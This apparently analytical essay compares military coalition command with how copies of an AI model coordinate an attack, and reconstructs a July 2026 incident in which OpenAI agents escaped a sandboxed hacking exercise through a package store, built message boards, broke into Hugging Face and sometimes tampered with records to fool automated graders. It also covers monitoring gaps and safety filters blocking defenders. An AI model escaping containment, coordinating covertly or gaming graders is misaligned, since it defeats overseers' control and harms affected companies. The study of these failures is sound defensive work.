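The steady rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Morey's main model assumes that each step toward central command helps by a similar amount. The estimate for independent commands therefore depends heavily on the other rows and only a little on its own three cases. When he dropped that assumption, the general order remained, but the estimates became less certain. The difference between unified commands and states outside any coalition is unlikely to be chance. But if joint and unified commands were equally good, a gap as large as the one in the table would still appear about 45 percent of the time. His data are therefore little help in deciding whether a coalition that already has a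 working committee should replace it with one commander. The figures come from a conference paper later published as *Centralized command and coalition victory* (Morey, 2020).

Another problem is that each coalition is recorded at its most integrated moment. The western allies of the First World War count as having a unified command, although they had one for less than eight months out of 51. A coalition that collapses in six weeks has no time to develop one, so its weak command may be a result of its quick defeat rather than the cause. Members who trust each other are also more likely to share a commander and to fight hard, which would make unified command look more effective than it is.

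Selection could also work in the other direction. Morey observes that states usually give up control of their armies only when they have no other choice, as in March 1918. If coalitions tend to adopt unified command when they are close to losing, its record may understate how much it helps. The statistics can't show which effect is larger.

Data on battles avoid some of these problems, since a long war contains many battles. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer studied 492 major battles in 62 wars between 1900 and 2003. Armies that fought alongside a partner won almost 54 percent of the time, and armies that fought alone won 45 percent. So the difficulty of coordinating doesn't generally outweigh what partners contribute. But coalitions that included American forces account for much of the advantage, and other coalitions did no better than armies fighting alone.

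It is more useful to compare coalitions by whether their partners had fought together before. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently done so in a major battle won nearly 60 percent of the time, against 40 percent for the rest. A coalition counted as experienced if the partners had shared a major battle in an earlier war within 25 years, or had fought together earlier in the same war. The gap appeared both among coalitions that outnumbered the enemy and among those that were outnumbered, but not among all-democratic coalitions or those with American forces.

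Practice is a plausible explanation. The British and French at Ypres had learned on the Marne what they could ask of each other. But if partners who lose their first battle together go home, they never appear in the data as an experienced coalition, and the coalitions that remain would win more often even if experience taught them nothing. The figures also don't compare command structures. *Organizing for performance* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2020) does, using case studies of Anglo-French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second. It concludes that the best structure depends on how much each partner contributes, because the structure has to use those contributions efficiently and discourage partners from leaving the fighting to others.

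*How Friends Fight* (Mahoney 2023), a dissertation on coalition wars over the same period, finds that shared command institutions improved strategy when the partners had similar bargaining power and made it worse when they did not. These institutions give members credible information about one another, which solves some bargaining problems but aggravates others.

### For and against one commander

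The case for unity of command is strongest when a coalition has a scarce resource that only one member can use at a time. That resource was reserves in 1918 and landing craft in the Second World War. Winston Churchill wanted to invade the Balkans, and the debate ended largely because Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme allied commander, refused to divert any craft from the invasion of France. Morey adds that American military ownership of the craft helped. A committee might have divided them between two invasions and left both too weak. In the Crimean War, four powers shared command, and every action required new negotiations, which often caused delay and left them without a clear plan.

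A single commander can also change the plan when it fails. Before the 1948 war against Israel, the Arab states agreed on a coordinated attack from several directions, but the plan broke down before the fighting started. They had independent commands and little ability to make a new plan, so they attacked separately, and Israel could deal with them one at a time.

The drawback of a single commander is that one error can misdirect every army. Suppose a coalition has three armies, and any general misjudges a campaign one time in five. Under a single commander, all three armies go wrong together 20 percent of the time. With three independent generals, all three go wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but at least one does so 49 percent of the time. Whether separate command is safer therefore depends on whether the coalition can survive one member's mistake. The coalition on the Western Front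 in 1918 might not have survived one, because a break in either army's line would have exposed the other. In August 1813 the allies could lose at Dresden and still win the campaign, because the other two armies were far away and had just beaten the marshals in front of them.

Central approval can cause delay even without a committee. In Kosovo, aircrews sometimes needed permission from the air operations centre before attacking Serbian air defences that had briefly become visible. *Friction and Operational Problems*, from Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes many opportunities that were lost as a result. The centre was a military headquarters, so removing NATO's 19 governments from the process would not have prevented these delays.

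A commander also can't easily hold a coalition together by overruling its members. American military doctrine strongly prefers unity of command, but Cappella Zielinski and Grauer warn that imposing it on unwilling partners may undermine the joint effort. They also warn that no commander should expect a partner to submit as willingly as Sir John French did on the Marne. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian pilots under American command abandoned 40 bombing missions because they doubted the targets were lawful or feared too many civilian deaths. They were following Australian rules, and nobody punished them. Morey lists the coalition of Bolivia and Peru, which fought Chile in the War of the Pacific from 1879, as a unified command, yet the Bolivian president withdrew his best troops because he feared that losing them would leave him open to a coup.

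## How unified an AI attacker is

Generals in a coalition quarrel partly because each has his own country to protect. The second premise of the case for the attacker is that copies of an AI model can act together far more easily than a coalition can, because they have no countries to protect. But "unified" can mean several things, and a group of copies can be unified in some of these senses and not in others.

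### Weights, aims, memory and plans

Copies of an AI might share model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to input. They might also share an aim, a memory that makes what one copy learns available to all, or a plan for what each copy does and when. One person working alone has the equivalent of all four, which may be why people tend to assume that a group of copies does too.

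Suppose someone starts a thousand copies of one model and gives each a different task. One copy looks for flaws in a hospital's software while another guards the same hospital against intruders, so these two are opponents even though their weights are identical. If the person instead tells all thousand to break into the hospital, they share an aim, but when one copy finds a working password, the other 999 keep guessing. A common file of findings would give them a shared memory, but they might then all log in during the same minute, which would set off an alarm. To avoid that, they need a plan under which one copy logs in while the others do something else.

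Training might also leave a model with an aim that stays the same across tasks, which is often what people who worry about rogue AI have in mind. Even then, the copies share a goal only if the aim doesn't refer to the copy that holds it. For example, copies that all aim to get a certain program running on as many computers as possible have the same goal, but if each copy aims to keep itself running, their goals differ and they may compete for the same machines.

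### The case for cheap cooperation

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copied minds could cooperate unusually closely. He was writing about emulations, software that imitates a human brain well enough to do a person's work. Emulations could be copied easily, and the copies would then become less alike as they had different experiences. Shulman thought competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to social insects.

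A worker bee can die defending its hive because its relatives pass on its genes. An AI copy facing deletion may have even less to lose, since a nearly identical copy can carry on its work. A LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attributes most of the advantages Shulman described to how easy it is to duplicate such minds and preserve the ones with useful traits. For example, a group could test a hundred members for loyalty, keep the best one and replace the rest with copies of it. But this argument is about which groups would win after a long period of copying and selection, so it doesn't show that copies of a model would cooperate this well when they first met.

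In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom observed that large human groups can almost never achieve complete unity of purpose. He argued that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the problems this causes. He also pointed out that the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole, so the system could save much of what companies spend on supervising employees.

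If Bostrom is right, an attacker made up of copies with a common aim avoids several of the coalition's problems. The copies have no reason to exaggerate in their reports, as the division managers in Alonso and colleagues' model do, or to leave the work to others. They would be a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, although delays and mistakes make even such a team less effective.

Bostrom's argument also takes the common goal as given, since he includes it in the definition of a copy clan. Similarly, *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains his better-known term "singleton" as something internally coordinated and without opponents. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the single powerful mind that some writers expect as having well-integrated beliefs, values and actions. A common goal integrates only the values, so copies reading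 different things in different places have to exchange messages to bring their beliefs and actions into line.

### What a common aim doesn't provide

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of AI agents to networks of ordinary computers. The computers in such a network have no rival interests, but they still end up with conflicting records, wait for the slowest machine to finish and spend time communicating. Teams of agents have all the same problems.

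Copies of an AI can't avoid some delay when they pool information. By Radner's formula, pooling a thousand reports takes at least 11 steps, or just under two minutes at ten seconds a step. But an attacker may have to hide its messages. If each copy can send only one message an hour without attracting attention, the same 11 steps take 11 hours.

Each copy can also read only a limited number of messages from the others, because a language model can take in only so much text at once. This limit is called its context window. If a thousand copies each write a 200-word report every ten minutes, they produce 200,000 words in that time. A copy with a 750,000-word window that read every report would fill it in under 40 minutes, leaving no space for its own work. The group therefore has to summarize its reports or send each one only to the copies that need it. Either way, some copies will miss information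 that would have mattered to them.

Identical copies of an AI can duplicate more work than attackers that differ from one another. If a thousand copies each pick one of a thousand leads at random, without exchanging messages, they will examine about 632 different leads. Copies that have the same weights and have read the same list may examine even fewer, because they are likely to find the same lead most promising. A simple rule that assigns lead 1 to copy 1, lead 2 to copy 2, and so on would solve this. But somebody has to number the copies, give them all the same list, and send them the new one when it changes.

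### The agents' message board in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face offer the best look so far at how a large group of AI agents organizes itself during an attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the message board they used. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

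On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, each supposedly cut off from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents never used this channel, so sharing a model wasn't enough to make an agent part of the group.

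Many of the agents on the board had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The tools found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The labels could overlap, and nobody checked them closely. They suggest that most of the agents joined without needing orders because they were in the same situation.

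After an agent showed on 11 July that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours, and none of them needed a contract or a government's consent to join.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercises but would tell the others something useful. One agent tried to crash its own working environment to see whether it would restart, and never reported back. Within ten minutes the others were warning against repeating the test. Long-running agents sought volunteers among agents with little working time left.

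This resembles the self-sacrifice Shulman predicted, but some of the agents had to be talked into it. One promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. It went ahead after another agent argued that its exercise was already spoiled and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment dropped its own, riskier version minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its exercise was too high. The agents had private stakes and bargained over them briefly. Many volunteers believed their own exercises were lost, so they sacrificed little. An OpenAI researcher also said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, so their willingness may have come from that training rather than from being copies. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free riding.

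The group had coordinators but no single commander. The most active, which called itself PHASEONE[big], took up organizing partly because it saw "too many duplicate efforts". It issued about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face. Even agents with identical exercises didn't share a memory. PHASEONE[big] had the same exercise as the agent that founded the board, but had to ask that agent for its notes.

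The agents invented rules to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could become the "owner" of a shared file, tell others to hold off on changing it, or veto a proposal. Once, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it after returning. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files even though it had asked for them to be left alone.

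Anyone could post on the board under any name, so one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody had wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board published keys for this. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Good ideas could also spread slowly. The board grew so crowded that reading the full list of messages became a problem, and on the evening of 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and about eight hours after that an agent clearly copied the practice for the first time.

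The agents didn't always agree about what was acceptable. One recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested the plan accepted the veto.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut the agents down. Activity then fell sharply. The investigators attributed this both to the lost runs, which included many members besides the coordinators, and to the attack having produced little that helped with the scorer, so the drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders.

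Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone, but they had no comparison group to test this. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records, and warned that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

### Teams and single agents in controlled tests

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, though with much smaller groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In others they all talked to each other, took direction from a central agent, or did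 both. The table shows the success rate of a single agent and how the weakest and strongest kinds of team changed it.

| Task | Single agent | Weakest team | Strongest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

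The changes are relative, so the strongest team in financial analysis succeeded about 63 percent of the time. Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and team structures.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, laid out the ingredients and made the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, then used up its budget on messages about what the others were doing. Some parts of an attack resemble the financial analysis, and others resemble the Minecraft tasks. Testing stolen passwords at a thousand companies is easy to divide among agents, while moving through one company's network step by step is much harder to divide.

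Even when coordination helped, teams used more tokens, the units of text that models process, than a single agent did. The increase ranged from 58 percent when team members worked separately to 515 percent when they had both a central agent and direct contact with each other. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. If the threshold holds, more capable attackers may do better with fewer copies, and coordination would matter less to them.

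These comparisons hold computing constant, which may not be realistic for an attacker running on stolen machines. It might accept a team that uses six times as much computing if the team finishes first. The experiment mainly measured success, so it doesn't settle how finishing times compare. Its strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also older than those on the July message board.

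*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested a problem closer to the hospital case. It split the necessary information among the agents and compared each team's success rate with that of a single agent that had all of it. The success rate was 15 to 49 percent lower for teams of two, and 80 to 100 percent lower for teams of 50 on the two harder levels. As teams grew, the agents communicated more sparsely, even though they had more information to share. So AI agents with the same goal can fail to combine what each of them knows, as the supplier, the hospital and the bank might. The July agents did better with a far larger group, possibly because most of their work didn't require any one agent to have all the information. The others could usually build on a single agent's discovery.

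A team's structure also affects its coordination costs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency doesn't change in proportion to the number of agents, and that structured coordination can limit the overhead.

Copies may also add less than their number suggests if they don't each contribute independent evidence. The French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling on a rope together each pulled less hard than they did alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) looks for a similar loss in the answers of AI teams and estimates how many of a team's members contribute independent evidence. In some cases, that number stops rising as more agents are added.

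A standard formula from statistics shows how such a ceiling can arise. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ agents' estimates is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth only five. Copies with the same weights probably make many of the same mistakes, so an attacker may overlook the same trap a thousand times. Defenders with different training and tools have a better chance of noticing one another's errors.

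### Attacks that need more than one agent

If coordination is difficult for attackers too, defenders might benefit from making attacks depend on it. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, tried this in a small simulation. Three Red agents faced three Blue ones on an 8×8 grid for 40 turns. Each side followed written rules and gathered resources for its own projects. A language model revised Red's rules over 30 rounds to increase Red's lead over Blue, while Blue's rules stayed the same. The scores rewarded progress and survival and penalized attacks on one's own side.

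At first, an attack succeeded 25 percent of the time. Kumar and colleagues changed this to 5 percent for an agent attacking alone and 60 percent if one of its allies stood next to the target. Under the new rule, the gap between Red's average score and Blue's higher one widened from 0.27 to 0.66. Red drew level in only one of the 30 rounds. The revisions did include the tactic of gathering around a target, but Red couldn't do it reliably.

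Kumar and colleagues didn't test the weaker solo attacks separately, so that change may account for part of the decline. Each condition was a single run that scored each new set of rules on only two games. The agents also couldn't see who was on their side, which made cooperation harder than it would be for copies that can identify each other. Red was also a poor attacker. Under the original rules, a 20-line program that only hunted Blue agents eliminated all three by the eighth turn. The simulation supports the idea that a need for coordination can hinder attackers, but it is far too small to show how much that need would hinder a capable one.

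### How much a lower overhead is worth

Imagine an attack that would take one copy 100 hours. Ten of those hours consist of steps that have to follow one another, and $n$ copies can divide the other 90. If each copy also adds $c$ hours of coordination, the attack takes

$$T(n) = 10 + \frac{90}{n} + cn \text{ hours.}$$

| Copies | No overhead | One minute per copy | One hour per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
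| 1 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 29 |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 27 | 1,010 |

With one minute of overhead per copy, the best group has about 73 members and finishes in 12.5 hours. With an hour per member, which is closer to what a group of institutions might need, the best group has nine or ten members and finishes in 29 hours. Reducing the overhead by a factor of 60 makes the whole job only 2.3 times as fast, because the ten hours of sequential steps don't shrink. A good reporting structure would keep the overhead from growing in proportion to the group's size, which would help both sides.

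An AI attacker has some coordination overhead, but less than a coalition does. The difference is clearest in reaching agreement and getting permission, where the July agents did in hours what takes governments and companies days or months. There is much less evidence that an attacker is better at pooling scattered information or dividing up connected work, except that software carries out each step faster. Nobody has measured the difference by giving the same task to a group of agents and a group of institutions.

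A deliberate attacker could avoid some of the difficulties of the July agents, who met by accident and had to invent their rules as they went. It could begin with numbered copies, signed messages and a division of labour. But it would also face problems that the July agents largely escaped, because defenders who discovered its channel could block it or post false instructions there. The copies would then have to spend time working out which messages came from each other.

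## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as the defenders experienced it

OpenAI found the July agents' first message channel and took it offline on 5 July, but the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of what their staff saw and did. From these accounts, we can work out what each company knew and when, and how much of the delay arose because two companies were involved instead of one.

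The attackers were OpenAI's models. OpenAI was running them through hacking exercises called ExploitGym in a research network that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents could reach a store of approved software packages, and they misused it to exchange messages and to get out of the network. OpenAI gives its account in detail in a technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face's account comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a longer timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July.

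### Who knew what, and when

All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the package store | Nobody on record |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | One OpenAI team, at about that time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the research network, but the test run continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
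| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have administrator access, takes the store offline and fixes part of the problem | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody on record |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not who the attacker was |
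| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affects its data | Neither company knows of the connection |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets a new alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | Matching credentials show that both companies are investigating one event | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |
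| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models behind most of the attack | OpenAI |

The first signs came from training runs where agents had been given tasks they couldn't complete. On 8 May an agent that needed files from the internet tried to break into the package store and failed. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others began to reply and add their own. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI's report doesn't mention what the team did about it.

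The on-call staff who investigated the alert of 27 June traced it to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. They may have been less alarmed because hacking is expected in a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before the alert and kept it until 5 July. OpenAI found out only because the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the store late on 4 July.

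The responders replaced the store, closed the route to administrator access and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July. Tests resumed the next day. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new store went online, agents reached the internet through it by another route. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But the on-call staff had identified the board eight days before the outage led to an investigation, and another team had seen it in May.

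The agents extracted internal information, including credentials, from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, in which the last of about 17,600 recovered actions came at 14:14 on 13 July. By then Hugging Face had cut the agents' network access. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

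OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, but the technical report gives 17 July.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in to its own systems. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first account as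 the victim's view, to which OpenAI added what Hugging Face couldn't have known.

### Delays inside and between the companies

The table below sorts the main delays by where they arose. Some of them overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Delay | Length | Where |
|---|---|---|
| From a team seeing the first message board to OpenAI closing it (26 May–5 July) | About 40 days | Within OpenAI |
| From the first alert to closing the board (27 June–5 July) | 8 days | Within OpenAI |
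| From the agents' return to the internet to the next alert (8–19 July) | 11.5 days | Within OpenAI |
| From the first leak at Hugging Face to the agents' last action there (11–13 July) | 2.4 days | Within Hugging Face |
| From that last action to Hugging Face's disclosure (13–16 July) | About 3 days | Between them |
| From the disclosure to OpenAI's inquiry (16–17 July) | 1 day | Between them |
| From the inquiry to the match (17–20 July) | 3 days | Between them |
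| From the alert of 19 July to the first steps to stop the tests | 5.6 hours | Within OpenAI |
| From the match to the last known shutdown (20–29 July) | 9 days | Within OpenAI |

The full week from 13 to 20 July overstates the delay between the companies, because Hugging Face spent part of the first three days working out what had happened, and OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents of anything new until the 19th. Once OpenAI had found the credentials and asked about them, the two companies made the connection on the same day. Even the full week is short compared with the about 40 days between the first sighting of the message board inside OpenAI and its removal.

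If one owner had run both companies with the same alarms and staff, the agents would probably still have broken into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, because the delays that mattered before then were all inside OpenAI. The owner might have identified the attackers up to a week earlier, but the agents had already taken their last action in Hugging Face's systems on 13 July.

If the companies had recognised the connection on 17 July, OpenAI could have cleaned up the package store before agents running on a different research model regained administrator access to it on 19 July. Those agents used key material and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and then spread through the connected network. When OpenAI made its inquiry, its responders already knew that its agents had recently broken out of their limits, and Hugging Face may already have had the name of OpenAI's server in its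 logs. The companies had a working link, but neither knew what to ask. OpenAI asked whether its data was safe, so neither side had a reason to bring up what it knew about the attacker.

One longer delay might also have come from the need to pass information between the companies. On 26 May OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, which were exposed on the public internet, to create files and a small program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. A warning then could have prompted Hugging Face to look for more exposed credentials, such as the 14 that the agents found on its site on 10 July. But OpenAI's report doesn't make clear whether anybody at the company understood in May what the agents had done at Hugging Face. If nobody did, the delay arose inside OpenAI, which did not yet have anything to pass on.

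The breach therefore gives little support to the claim that attackers gain their lead because the defence is divided among separate institutions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in one company's monitoring and governance, and to warning signs that its staff missed. But coordination inside OpenAI was also poor. Between May and early July, at least three groups of employees each had some of the relevant information, but the leaders who could have acted on all of it did not have it. The race model assumed that a hypothetical single owner would need no time to share information or authorise a response. OpenAI's experience suggests that both take time even within one organisation.

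This changes the argument more than it defeats it. The agents spread a useful discovery among themselves within hours, while word of their message board did not reach the right people at OpenAI for weeks. AI attackers may have an advantage over any large human organization, whether or not it has partners. If so, merging the defenders into one body would reduce that advantage less than the four-premise argument implies.

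The boundary between the companies may also have mattered little here because each could stop the agents on its own systems without the other's consent. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access, and OpenAI could end its own tests. The companies also already did business together and had no government to consult. We can't tell from the breach how long two reluctant states would take to shut down a data centre they both depended on.

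### Would an earlier stop have worked?

If OpenAI had ended the run on 27 June, it would have stopped the agents 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A longer investigation might also have led it to the administrator access that the agents had gained the day before. But stopping the run and starting another might not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July and fixed what it had found, and they were back on the internet three days later. How much an earlier stop helped would have depended on whether the staff used it to learn about the message board as well as the flaw.

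OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. It claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 19 July the staff took 5.6 hours to begin stopping the tests, so a day's warning would have been more than enough at that pace. But on 27 June the staff had a warning and let the run continue. OpenAI was also assessing its own system in hindsight, when it already knew the signs of the attack.

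Acting also took time, even after everyone agreed what to do. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, the company had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models. But it didn't stop training and running the main model and its derivatives until 25 July, and it found and shut down another version from the family on 29 July. OpenAI needed no outside party's agreement for any of this, and it still took nine days to find and stop every version.

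### The weekend

At Hugging Face, about three-quarters of the time between the first leak and the agents' last action fell on a weekend, because 11 July was a Saturday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number of recovered actions for each day:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
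| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

About two-thirds of the agents' actions came on Saturday and Sunday, with an average of one every 11 seconds on Saturday. OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They had therefore done much of the damage by early Sunday, before a team returning to work on Monday morning could have seen it.

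Hugging Face says its staff responded around the clock once they knew about the attack. It also changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that they hadn't done so reliably that weekend. OpenAI's three main discoveries also fell on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). Staff investigated each time, but it's impossible to know how the weekend affected their judgement. A deliberate attacker would have reason to prefer weekends, although these agents had no apparent reason to.

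Missed signals also delayed the defenders. Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced alerts, but nobody gave them high enough priority, so they weren't connected while the attack was running, according to noze. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute who co-wrote a post-mortem with other security specialists, adds that each early probe was too weak to count as an emergency. The four organizations in the hospital case had the same difficulty, but Hugging Face was a single company, legally free to look at all its own logs.

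Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and says the combination of signals the model found revealed the break-in. This is consistent with noze's account if the model connected the signals only after the agents had got far into the network. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the hour of the first warning, so we can't tell how much sooner the model detected the break-in than a human analyst would have.

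### The models that refused to help

After detecting the attack, Hugging Face needed to find out what the agents had taken. It used AI tools to reconstruct the attack and list the affected credentials in hours, and estimated that this would normally have taken days. No comparison test supports that estimate, but the size of the log makes it plausible. Reading 17,600 actions at one minute each would take one person 293 hours, or a team of ten almost four working days.

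According to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the responders found after decoding the agents' messages. If a company cancels only a quarter of its stolen credentials, the attackers can use any of the others to get back in.

Hugging Face had first sent its logs to leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The work required submitting many real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The switch also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

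The refusals were a coordination cost even though the model developers had no conflict with Hugging Face. The developers had set a rule in advance to stop attackers, but it also stopped a defender because it relied on a test that couldn't tell the two apart. The allied generals of 1813 could follow their rule because each could usually tell whether he was facing Napoleon. OpenAI's agents faced fewer restrictions than the defenders because the company had reduced the agents' refusals to measure how well they could hack.

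None of the accounts gives the number of hours Hugging Face lost. The number was probably small, since the whole reconstruction took only hours, and the refusals may have delayed that work without delaying the effort to cut off the agents. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to find a substitute model, because its business is hosting AI models and it had the computers to run one. A hospital might have had neither the computers nor anyone who could set up the software. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for approved security users, but it announced this on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last action.

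The agents' records were also hard to interpret because, Lee writes, they were full of the agents' musings and of exercise code that looked like real tools for hiding in a computer. The responders couldn't tell the exercise code from real tools, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Boyd had described how a side could confuse its opponents on purpose, but these agents did it by accident because they generated so much text. Lee helped write the post-mortem he was promoting, though Hugging Face's team had reviewed it.

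### A test the agents wanted to pass

The delays might have been different if the AI system had been trying to defeat the defenders. These agents were seeking answers to their exercises. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. In a later investigation, it found that they sometimes tampered with their records to deceive the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

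A deliberate attacker would have had good reason to stay quieter. The agents revealed their presence on 4 July by overloading the service they depended on for messages. Without that crash, OpenAI might not have found their administrator access for some time. A patient attacker could also have spread the Saturday's work over a month, which would have made each signal even weaker and might have lengthened OpenAI's 40-day delay.

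Other factors probably made the defenders slower than usual. OpenAI's staff were watching a test in which the agents were meant to break into things, so the worst signs looked partly normal. If the same scan had come from an unknown computer outside the company, they might have blocked it the same day. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products, and by its account those safeguards would have flagged the activity. It isn't clear whether these effects outweigh the carelessness of the agents.

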